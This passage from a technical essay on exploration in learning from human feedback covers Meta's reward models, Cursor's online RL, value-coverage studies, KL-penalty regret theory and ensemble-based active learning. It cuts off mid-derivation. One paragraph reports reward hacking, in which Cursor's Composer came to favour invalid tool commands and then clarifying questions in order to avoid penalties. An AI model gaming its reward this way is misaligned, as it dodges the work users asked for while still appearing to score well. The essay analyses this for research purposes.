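Nie and colleagues widen the range somewhat by drawing candidates from several models, including larger ones that they do not deploy. They also prioritize prompts for which the reward model's scores vary widely between responses. This resembles an upper confidence bound method, but a wide spread shows only that the reward model scores the responses differently. Each score may have little uncertainty and still be quite wrong.

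An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a model, called arms. Nie and colleagues usually gave each arm 10% of traffic and measured the results over a week. This is real exploration, because poor results in the first hour don't decide the outcome. With only two or three arms, however, developers learn which version did better overall but may not learn which of its many changes was responsible. They also can't learn how a more candid version would do unless someone has built one.

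These tests can correct a reward model's overestimates. Nie and colleagues deployed eight versions after the public launch, and all but one, the twelfth version overall, increased engagement. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had optimised too hard against the reward model and have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

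A reward model that is too pessimistic is harder to catch. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* recommends checking a new version's predicted hearts before release, alongside other tests, and holding back versions expected to do worse. Given the correlation of 0.95, that would usually be right. But it makes the choice of versions greedy, which risks the hot stove effect with whole models as the arms. A version that the reward model underrates never reaches users, so their feedback can't correct the error.

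Neither of these Meta systems learns a separate policy for each person, and hearts are too rare to train one. Someone who receives 20 replies a day and reacts at the average rate gives one heart every 50 days. An assistant that adapts to individuals therefore has to rely mostly on what each user writes, and it can try few styles on someone who may leave after a few bad replies.

### Training on live signals every few hours

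Most developers still update their models in batches. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for learning from users' conversation histories and follow-up messages, but it tests the method on a fixed dataset and leaves continual updating to future work. Nie and colleagues released their eight versions over about nine months.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models much faster. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion, which the user accepts or rejects. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

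They illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more elaborate reward of this kind, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. This implies only about 1% more accepted suggestions in total, so most of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected.

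This is much closer to a textbook bandit than Meta's hearts are, because nearly every suggestion gets a clear response and the reward comes from users rather than from a reward model. It also carries the usual risk of getting stuck, because the model learns nothing from situations where it makes no suggestion. Random variation in the policy and the volume of requests offer some protection. A situation that arises once in a million requests still comes up 400 times a day, so even a 1% chance of making a suggestion gives four trials a day.

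Cursor has applied the same approach to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report releasing a new version as often as every five hours. They derive the reward from users' responses and base part of it on the edits the model makes. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

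Short intervals between updates keep the training data close to what the current model does. To test the benefit, Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from either recent traffic or the traffic of older versions. Use among active users was 10.6% higher with the recent prompts. But recent data is not necessarily more varied. If a model gives only agreeable replies, even hourly updates will train it only on reactions to agreeable replies.

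Frequent updates also do not fix a faulty reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so these commands were never penalised. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. In both cases the model had explored enough to find a response that avoided a penalty, and further training on the same reward would have made that response more common. Cursor solved the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. It noticed the second when the share of responses with edits fell steeply, and changed the reward.

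## How similar candidate responses hide what users prefer

Users cannot express a preference if none of the candidate replies reflect it. For example, a grieving user who wants religious comfort cannot show this when every reply is secular. More frequent updates and a better reward cannot reveal such preferences.

### Why learning a preference takes a contrast

Suppose the reward for a reply y to a grieving user is

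r(y) = q(y) + w · f(y),

where f(y) is 1 if the reply affirms the user's faith and 0 if it doesn't, w is the value users place on that (negative if they dislike it), and q(y) covers everything else about the reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice between two replies depends only on the difference in reward:

r(y) − r(y′) = q(y) − q(y′) + w · [f(y) − f(y′)].

If both replies are secular, the last term is zero whatever w is, so even a million such comparisons would fit w = 2 and w = −2 equally well. The reward model may predict all of these choices accurately, since they depend on q alone. Testing it on similar data therefore wouldn't reveal that its score for a religious reply is an extrapolation.

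Such sets are common because developers usually sample each candidate independently. If an assistant affirms faith in 4% of its replies, a set of four contains at least one such reply with probability 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. The other 85% of sets contribute nothing to the estimate of w. A very large dataset would still include some useful comparisons, but more data of the same kind doesn't help for prompts where the assistant almost never affirms faith.

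### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues, a team mainly at Meta, measured how much this happens with real assistants. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) for a nationally representative survey. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose one of four responses to each.

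For 70% of the prompts, the responses differed on one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (diversity, tolerance and a say in decisions). Three of the four responses were hand-picked, one from each end of the dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score on it.

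People differed widely within each country, but the five countries were much alike. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o as a judge to place every answer relative to the balanced response. The judge was right on 80% to 91% of the hand-picked responses, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models' scores leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

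The models' English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues got this figure by counting the people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% do not necessarily dislike what assistants write. Participants chose the default Llama reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the default reply usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked ones, which would have given that side two of the four options. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, but a substantial share in every country remains on the survival side.

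The scores probably also exaggerate how much people differ, because each person's score rests on few choices. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so an American who chose the default reply 61% of the time would have only about three scored choices on each dimension. After three choices, someone choosing at random among the hand-picked responses has a 30% chance of scoring within a sixth of either extreme. Each model's score averages over all the prompts, so it varies less by chance.

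The argument about coverage requires only that some people want traditional or survival-oriented replies and that models seldom offer them. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over the models they tested, a set of four independent samples contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time.

### Why a higher temperature does not help

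An obvious remedy is to make sampling more random by raising the *temperature*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score z and picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 0 it always picks the top-scoring token, and a higher T raises the chance that it picks another.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent rise in coverage as the temperature went from 0 to 1. One of their prompts comes from a procrastinating user who wants to chat. At a temperature of 1, all four of GPT-4o's replies began with "Of course!" and included a question about what was on the user's mind. The wording differed, but none of the replies included a suggestion to get back to work.

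Temperature acts on single tokens, but the values in a reply depend on many tokens together. The same secular consolation can be worded in many ways, and raising the temperature mostly switches between those wordings. To produce a religious reply, the sampler would usually have to pick an unlikely token early on, and a temperature high enough to make that common would also produce more nonsensical tokens.

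Tests suggest that raising the temperature above 1 does not reliably make responses more varied. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, while the same number of human ideas covered 28. At 2.0, the output was often incoherent. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports no simple relationship between temperature and variety of meaning at settings from 0 to 2, and the output of some model families varied unexpectedly little at 2.

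The gap between answers' scores can be too large for a higher temperature to produce the desired variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the top two answers differed in score by more than 14. The odds between two answers are exp(gap/T), where T is the temperature, so turning a gap of 14 into odds of 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

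### Asking for different responses

The models can write traditional replies but seldom do so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. Because the model writes all four in a single text, each can depend on the ones before it, and once the set contains one kind of response, another of the same kind becomes less likely. The researchers call this *negatively correlated sampling*. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%.

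Spreading similar replies across different sets explains only part of this gain. If a reply to a given prompt is traditional with probability p, four independent samples include at least one traditional reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and rearranging the same replies cannot raise this above 4p. The improvement is greatest at p = 1/4, where coverage rises from 68% to 100%, a factor of 1.46. Spreading alone could therefore have raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to at most 22%, and of survival values from 30% to at most 44%. The rest must come from the instruction, which made these replies more common.

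Jang and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simpler setting. They measured how far a model's answers were from a target distribution, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call and 0.03 when it listed many answers in a single call. For OLMo 2, an open model, the distance with one answer per call was 0.24 before post-training and grew at every later stage, reaching 0.44. Developers usually draw candidates from finished assistants, which may therefore be worse at producing varied responses than the models they were trained from.

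Independent sampling could reach the same coverage with larger sets. Sets of four responses give 15% coverage, so reaching 60% would take at least 23 responses per set, and more if some prompts hardly ever produce a traditional reply. Few annotators could compare that many carefully.

### Training on both kinds of candidates

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better coverage leads to better learning. They took about 5,500 training prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values, and built three sets of candidate responses. The first set contained independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and the second contained the original PRISM responses, which were sampled independently from 21 models. The third contained negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o simulated an annotator with one fixed preference, such as traditional values, and picked the best response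 in each set. When two responses tied, the choice between them was arbitrary, so sets of similar responses added noise to the training data.

The researchers tried to teach each preference to two Llama models by four methods:

- *Prompt-steering* puts ten example prompts and their chosen responses into the model's instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate the chosen responses.
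- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains it to favour chosen over rejected responses, without a separate reward model.
- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the model write several responses to a prompt and makes the ones that score above their average more likely. Here the score came from the judge, which compared each response with a candidate from the dataset.

DPO and GRPO both started from the fine-tuned model. The same judge then compared each adapted model with the original on about 600 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means that the model had not moved towards the target value. These are the results for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the two values that models seldom express:

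| Target value | Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt-steering | 51% | 52% | 59% |
| Traditional | SFT | 50% | 54% | 71% |
| Traditional | DPO | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 62% | 59% | 79% |
| Survival | Prompt-steering | 43% | 52% | 53% |
| Survival | SFT | 52% | 60% | 78% |
| Survival | DPO | 58% | 60% | 85% |
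| Survival | GRPO | 57% | 62% | 88% |

Negatively correlated candidates beat the 21-model candidates in 31 of 32 comparisons across both models, all four values and all four methods. The exception was prompt-steering the smaller model towards survival values, where their win rate was 43%, against 49% for the 21-model candidates. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, probably because the original models already expressed them.

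The models also learned self-expression values better from the varied candidates, even though ordinary candidates often express them. With DPO, the larger model's win rate for these values rose from 59% with independent samples to 87% with varied ones. The formula for w predicts this result. If all candidates express a value equally, or none express it, choices among them cannot show that people want it.

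One model could beat 21 because the 21 models lean the same way. If each affirms faith in 4% of its replies, four replies from different models have the same 15% chance of including such a reply as four from one model. Using more models also adds differences in things like style and quality, which can interfere with learning. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on human choices from PRISM and found that they relied heavily on signs of which model had written a response. PRISM had also capped the 21-model candidates at 256 tokens, so they differed in length from the others. The comparison between the two Llama 3.3 70B datasets is cleaner because the same model wrote both.

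Optimisation pressure sometimes differed between datasets. With GRPO, the researchers strengthened the KL penalty where training would otherwise have collapsed, for instance into answering "no" to almost everything. As a result, when the larger model was learning survival values, η was eight times as high for the negatively correlated candidates as for the independent ones. DPO had no such difference between datasets, and its gains were just as clear. The GRPO penalties were also equal for the two single-model datasets when the larger model was learning traditional values, and the win rate still rose from 62% to 79%.

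### A gap from the start, not an abandoned option

A fair test of the exploration account would keep the raters and η fixed and change only the responses. The DPO comparison comes close to this. More varied candidates let the models learn preferences they had missed, so too little exploration, in the broad sense of too little variety in what raters see, can cause preference narrowing.

This differs from the candour example, in which the greedy learner dropped a style it had already tried. Here, most sets never contained the neglected kind of response, and the adapted models mostly stayed near 50%, as expected if their data held little information about the target value. If early luck were the cause, different models should also have leaned in different directions, but all 21 leaned the same way. This is weaker evidence, because developers use similar data and methods, so the models are not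 21 independent trials.

The remedy is also different. UCB1 and Thompson sampling start from a known list of arms, but nobody has a list of the kinds of reply that users might want. A kind of reply must appear among the candidates before an algorithm can test it further. The same limit applies to algorithms that select informative comparisons from an existing pool, such as the one in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026).

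Earlier rounds of feedback may still have created the gap by making traditional replies rare. But feedback isn't necessary for this kind of narrowing, since Jang and colleagues also found it in a Mistral model that its developer says was tuned to imitate examples, without RLHF. Zhang and colleagues sampled from finished models, so we can't tell from their results when traditional replies became rare.

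### Later tests and criticisms

An independent test of the sampling method gave mixed results. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked models to write school mathematics problems and feedback on essays, requesting 20 responses at once that represented "diverse instructional values". With Llama 3.3 70B, the average similarity in meaning between mathematics problems fell from 0.66 to 0.41, close to the 0.35 for problems in a published curriculum. For essay feedback, similarity stayed at 0.34, compared with 0.25 for teachers' comments.

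Even where the measured variety increased, the range of tasks changed less. Plain computation made up 81% of the models' mathematics problems under ordinary prompting and 64% under this and a similar method, against 49% in the curriculum. Problems in which students analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained rare. A general request for diversity may therefore fail to produce responses that differ in the way a developer needs. The phrase "diverse values" suits the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions well, but a developer who wanted to learn whether users prefer candid or agreeable replies would have to check that the candidates differ in candour.

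*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models give similar responses and concluded that developers need to change how they train them. Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticise the baseline for this finding, add that the paper has no human responses for comparison. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 81% of the answers mentioned a river, but less common comparisons also appeared, and prompting reliably increased the measured variety. This is consistent with negatively correlated sampling, which also works without retraining. Zhang and colleagues do have human data, but they compare what people choose with what models write. The replies people write themselves might also be less varied than their choices suggest.

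Good coverage is also not enough by itself. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning models with the values of different countries, contains clear differences between countries. DPO on each country's data improved the fit, but the adapted models kept only about 18% of the variation between the country profiles. A reward model can also learn the wrong patterns from varied candidates. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues later collected with their sampling method. One model wrote all the candidates in each set, so the reward models could no longer use authorship as a clue. But they did much worse on unseen choices by less educated annotators, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised traits of this group.

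### What the study leaves untested

The training experiments used a simulated annotator with one consistent preference. Real people disagree with each other, and they also care about accuracy, length and tone, any of which may outweigh the values expressed in a reply. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that these annotators had almost no overall preference for more agreeable responses. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the Community Alignment comparisons serves its users better. They consider their evidence that the new sampling method works weaker than their evidence that the old one fails, because they tested the new method on only two dimensions of value.

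They also leave live feedback to future work. Their candidates were fixed in advance, so no choice affected what anyone saw next, and the experiments cannot show whether coverage would shrink or recover over repeated updates. An annotator who sees four replies side by side can ignore the three they don't like. But a user normally gets one reply, so a developer would have to compare replies by giving different ones to different users. Some nonreligious grieving users would then receive religious comfort, and the developer would need enough reactions from them and from others to learn who wanted it.

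## Whether training on human feedback needs deliberate exploration

Bandit theory predicts that an assistant that wrongly gives up a kind of reply may never return to it. Wu and colleagues prove otherwise for learners that train with a KL penalty, whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds even if they never explore on purpose. Standard RLHF includes a KL penalty, so this result is a serious objection to the exploration account.

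### Why the penalty keeps every response in play

"Greedy" has a slightly different meaning in this result. The learner fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far, then adopts the policy that would be optimal if the fitted rewards were correct. It adds no bonus for uncertainty. But the policy is still random, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty spreads its probability over every response the reference model can produce.

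Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) = exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(η · r) over the reference model's responses to prompt x. The numerator is at least 1, since r is at least 0, and Z(x) is at most exp(η), since r is at most 1. The ratio therefore never falls below exp(−η), however badly the learner misjudges the response.

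In the candour example, the greedy learner never returned to candid replies after the first one scored 0 and the first agreeable one scored 1. With a KL penalty with η = 5 and a reference model that uses both styles equally often, the next reply is candid with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. As the average for agreeable replies falls towards 0.6, that probability rises to 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%, even if no candid reply has come up in the meantime. The learner then gives a candid reply about once in 21, which is often enough to correct its low estimate for candour.

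An epsilon-greedy learner's random trials add to its regret, but this learner can explore without added regret because the policy with the best value of J is itself random. If the true approval rate is 60% for agreeable replies and 70% for the alternative, the best policy at η = 5 still gives agreeable replies 38% of the time.

Wu and colleagues show that the loss in each round is at most η times an average squared error in the estimated rewards. After t comparisons this error is roughly proportional to 1/t, so total regret over T rounds grows at most like 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is about log T. They prove the result for the Bradley–Terry model and for a more general one that allows circular preferences. In their simulations, with six possible responses and η = 1, the greedy learner's regret was slightly higher than that of learners with an exploration bonus but grew at much the same rate.

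### Learning which response is best

A learner can identify the best response long before all its probabilities are accurate. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures only the loss from choosing the response that the reward model ranks first. Kang proves that for a greedy learner with a KL penalty, the expected total of this loss stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds there are.

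The proof requires the best response to beat every alternative by some minimum margin under every reward function the learner considers possible. Any reward function that ranks the wrong response first therefore differs detectably from the true one. The chance that it still fits the data best falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite. In Kang's simulations, with six responses and η between 1 and 3, the loss per round was close to zero well before the hundredth round.

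The margin condition is hard for a language model to meet, because the model can usually reword its best response without making it worse. The condition is more plausible for broad styles of reply. Kang's measure also does not capture preference narrowing. If 60% of grieving users prefer a secular reply, a reward model that ranks that reply first has no loss by this measure, even if it scores the religious reply that the other 40% want far too low.

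### How small the guaranteed chance can be

A probability can stay above zero and still be too small to be useful. Suppose that the reference model gives a certain kind of response 1% of the time, and that the reward model wrongly scores it at 0 and nearly everything else at 1. With η = 5, its probability can fall to

1% × e⁻⁵ = 0.0067%,

or about 67 showings in a million replies. If users react to one reply in a thousand, as with Meta's hearts, the expected number of reactions is 0.07. The assistant would have to give about 15 million replies to expect a single one.

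The absence of a heart also provides a little information. Suppose the learner has to determine whether users give this kind of response a heart 0.1% or 0.2% of the time. Sixty-seven showings without a heart would shift the odds towards the lower rate by only about 7%. Even if users clearly approved or disapproved at every showing, it would take about 5 million replies of all kinds to collect the 350 or so ratings needed to tell 70% approval from 60%.

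This is close to the worst case for a reward scale from 0 to 1. If the reward model scored the response only 0.4 below the others, the response's probability would be about 0.14%, which gives 1.4 expected reactions per million replies. But the scale may be too narrow. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1 means that people prefer the best response to the worst only 73% of the time. If they prefer it 95% of the time, the difference is 2.9, and a probability can fall to no less than exp(−2.9η) times its starting value. At η = 5, a response that starts at 1% could then fall to about four in a billion.

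### Conditions behind the guarantee

The limit also depends on the reference model staying fixed. If developers use each trained model as the reference for the next round, the probability of a response that the reward model keeps scoring too low can fall by another factor of exp(η) each round. After two rounds at η = 5, the 1% response could appear only once in 2.2 million replies.

The reference model must also be able to generate the response. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, but developers often restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which makes many texts impossible to generate.

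The learner must also be able to represent the true preferences. A single score per response may not fit the combined choices of people who disagree. The more general model avoids this problem, but it still learns only what share of people prefer one response to another, not which people. If no available reward function is correct, the learner chooses the one that best fits the comparisons it has, and rare responses have little influence on that fit.

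Wu and colleagues' algorithm also has a source of variety that a live assistant normally lacks. In each round, it draws the first response from the current policy and the second from the reference model. The 1% response therefore appears as the second option about 10,000 times in a million comparisons, however low its estimated reward. Regret counts only the first response, so these trials don't add to it. This sampling is reasonable with paid annotators, but users of a live product would receive half their replies from an older model.

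A learner can eventually learn without these extra draws. Kang's guarantee is for a learner that takes both responses from its current policy, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) proves a similar one for a learner that shows one response and receives a rating for it. Without the reference draws, however, the rare response may be shown dozens of times per million instead of thousands.

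The guarantee also weakens rapidly as optimisation pressure rises. Wu and colleagues give their bound a factor of exp(η), and Wang and colleagues trace a steeper one, η · exp(2η), in the proof for the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues' own bound for greedy learning is of order

η · exp(2η) · log T · log(N · T / δ),

where N is the number of reward functions that the learner considers and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For a million rounds at η = 1, this expression can be as low as about 1,400. At η = 5 it is at least 21 million, which is more than the learner could lose by getting every reply wrong. The bound then guarantees nothing for the first million replies, even before one counts its unstated constant.

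Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that a learner can do badly for a long time, which a weak bound alone does not show. Their example has two possible responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. The learner uses online DPO, so it draws both responses for each comparison from its current policy and then refits. If η is above about 11.5, there is a fixed chance that the policy stays at least 1/8 below the best value of J for ½ · exp(η/8) rounds. That is about 260 rounds at η = 50, 134,000 at η = 100 and 36 billion at η = 200.

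Values in this range occur in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that InstructGPT worked best with a weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 on the KL penalty, which corresponds to η between 50 and 100. The comparison is only rough, because reward models have different scales and training may stop long before the policy reaches its theoretical optimum.

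### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

Deliberate exploration could reduce the amount of feedback needed if the system could identify the most informative comparisons. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 responses, an algorithm selected two, and a simulated rater chose between them. These choices trained a reward model but left Gemini Nano unchanged. At test time, the system returned whichever of 100 new responses the reward model scored highest.

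The researchers estimated uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of ten small networks that each predict the reward. The networks start with different random weights and train on the same choices. Their predictions converge only where those choices are informative, so any remaining differences show where the data don't yet determine the reward.

The best algorithm was *double Thompson sampling*. It picks a network at random and takes the response that network rates highest, then keeps picking networks at random until one rates a different response highest. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. This method needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random selection reached with 30,000.

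On one prompt in the study, a learner got stuck much as in the candour example. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. An algorithm that favoured high estimated rewards, without considering uncertainty, came to predict that the other response would win, and did not correct this within 40,000 comparisons. Double Thompson sampling made the same mistake for a while, but its ensemble remained uncertain about the pair and eventually corrected the prediction. Dwaracherla and colleagues present this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors persist.

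Two years later, a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers updated the assistant as well as the reward model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters in four ways:

| Method | Updates to the assistant | Responses that the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all choices are in | Two random responses from the initial model |
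| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices | Two random responses from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current model |
| Exploring | After every 64 choices | The pair among those 16 that divides the ensemble most |

The exploring method uses an ensemble of 100 models. Each combines a fixed random network with another that learns from the rater's choices. The fixed networks keep the models different where there is little data. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and for each pair, every model predicts the probability that the rater will prefer the first response. The system then selects the pair with the highest variance among these predictions.

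Variance among the members measures how much they disagree, which is different from how unpredictable the rater's choice is. If all 100 members put the probability at 50%, the choice is a coin toss, but there is no disagreement for it to resolve. If half of them put it at 30% and half at 70%, the choice helps to show which half is right. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The method thus avoids some of the near-duplicate comparisons that make preferences hard to learn.

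The exploring method reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 choices as offline training did with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's response to the initial model's.

### How much of the gain comes from exploration

The tenfold saving comes from both exploration and online updating. An online learner improves its candidates as it goes, so raters spend less time comparing the initial model's weaker responses. Online training without deliberate exploration also did much better than offline training, though the researchers had to add a small positive number to the training signal to keep performance from collapsing after an initial improvement.

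Comparing the online and exploring methods isolates the effect of exploration. Exploration improved the win rate further, but Asghari and colleagues report the label saving only relative to offline training, so the tenfold figure does not measure what exploration adds. The exploring method also uses a more complex network to predict reward, but the researchers found that this network did not help the other methods, so the comparison is still fairly clean. In the 2024 study, by contrast, the language model never changed, so the saving there came from the choice of comparisons.

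The claim of a thousandfold saving is much less certain. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to their results and extended them to predict that a million choices with exploration would match a billion offline. They trained on 200,000 choices, so they had to extend the offline curve to 5,000 times that number.

Both studies also simulated their raters with reward models, which Google had built on larger language models and trained on real human choices. These raters answered every query and always followed the Bradley–Terry model. Real annotators may get tired, misunderstand long responses or change their standards, and users of a live product mostly give no feedback. The experiments also did not count the harm from showing someone a bad response in order to learn from it.

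Active selection does not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random selection in online DPO, using models of up to seven billion parameters and other models as judges. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent some failures. When one small model was trained with a particular safety judge, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by almost 10 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left the score about the same.

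Oh and colleagues tested a rule that selects prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, and then pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. This is quite different from choosing by disagreement in an ensemble. A large gap means that one response is already predicted to win, so the judgement adds little unless the prediction is wrong. Their result is therefore weak evidence against exploration guided by uncertainty about preferences, and better evidence that random pairs from a model that keeps updating are already quite informative.

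### When exploration goes to the wrong comparisons

An exploration bonus can even prevent learning, because a comparison reveals only the difference between two responses. Li and Yan give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. An existing method adds a bonus for uncertainty about how each response compares with a fixed baseline. If the baseline is the best response and the learner has not yet tried it, both poor responses look uncertain. The bonus makes the learner try them, but the learner compares them with each other, so it learns nothing about how they compare with the best one. With at least 16% probability, the learner remains far from the optimum for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with η.

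Always drawing the second response from the reference model can fail too. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 10, a good one 8, and the reference model's usual response 0. The excellent response beats the usual one 99.995% of the time and the good one beats it 99.97% of the time, so even thousands of these comparisons barely distinguish the two. In a direct comparison, the excellent response would beat the good one 88% of the time.

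This second problem affects the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose. They add a term to DPO that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones. In preliminary experiments, the algorithm matched other forms of DPO with less data. But it compares each new response with one from the reference model, which Li and Yan prove can be inefficient when the reference model is poor. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) also proves that existing bonuses can fail to direct exploration to neglected responses when training includes a KL penalty.

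Li and Yan instead compare responses from the two most recent policies, so the comparison response improves as the learner does. They prove that regret is of order T^((η+1)/(2η+1)), which approaches √T as η grows, and that it no longer grows exponentially with any feature of the problem. But their proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and the bound grows with the length of that list, which is enormous for a language model.

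### Eventual success and the cost of feedback

The greedy theorems are compatible with the experimental gains because the theorems show that a learner eventually corrects its mistakes, while the experiments measure how much feedback it needs to reach a given level. A learner with regret of 1,000 · log T and one with regret of 100 · log T both have logarithmic regret, but the first has ten times as much.

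Wang and colleagues work out when each approach has the better guarantee. In the bound for methods based on upper confidence bounds, the *eluder dimension* d replaces the factor exp(2η) · log T. It measures roughly how often a model that fits all its earlier data can still be wrong about a new prompt and response. Ignoring constants, greedy learning has the better bound when exp(2η) · log T is smaller than d. Over a million rounds, this requires d to be above about 100 at η = 1 and above about 300,000 at η = 5.

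Their simulation agrees with this pattern. It had three prompts, three responses and 5,000 rounds, with η between 0.5 and 2,000. At small and moderate values of η, the greedy learner had much lower regret than the learner with the bonus, because the penalty already produced enough variety and the bonus caused unnecessary trials. At high values, the greedy learner tended to stay with poor responses, and the learner with the bonus did better.

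As in a bandit with many good arms, a learner can have low regret and still neglect a preference. Here the reason is that errors about rare responses add little to regret. Suppose the reference model gives a response 1% of the time, its true reward is 1 while all others have 0.5, and the learner wrongly scores it at 0. With η = 5, the best policy would give this response 11% of the time, but the learner gives it 0.08% of the time. The loss in J is only about 0.02 per reply. Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues report average win rates, which can also stay high when a model neglects a preference, so their experiments do not show whether exploration recovers neglected preferences.

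Better selection is also limited by how rarely the assistant writes some kinds of response. If a kind of response makes up 0.0067% of what the assistant writes, a random pair contains it about 135 times in a million prompts, and a set of 16 about 1,080 times. Even if the ensemble always selected that response from the set, raters would see it at most eight times as often as with random pairs. Negatively correlated sampling could first raise the response's share, and an ensemble could then direct raters to the differences it has not yet learned to judge.

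## How reward maximisation narrows output even when preferences are known

Even if the learner has explored enough to know exactly what share of users prefers each kind of reply, the training objective may still favour giving nearly everyone the same answer.

### From 60–40 to 98–2

Take the grieving users again, of whom 60% prefer a secular reply and 40% a religious one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that fits these preferences is

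r(secular) − r(religious) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

If the reference model gives the two replies equally often, the optimal policy gives them in the ratio

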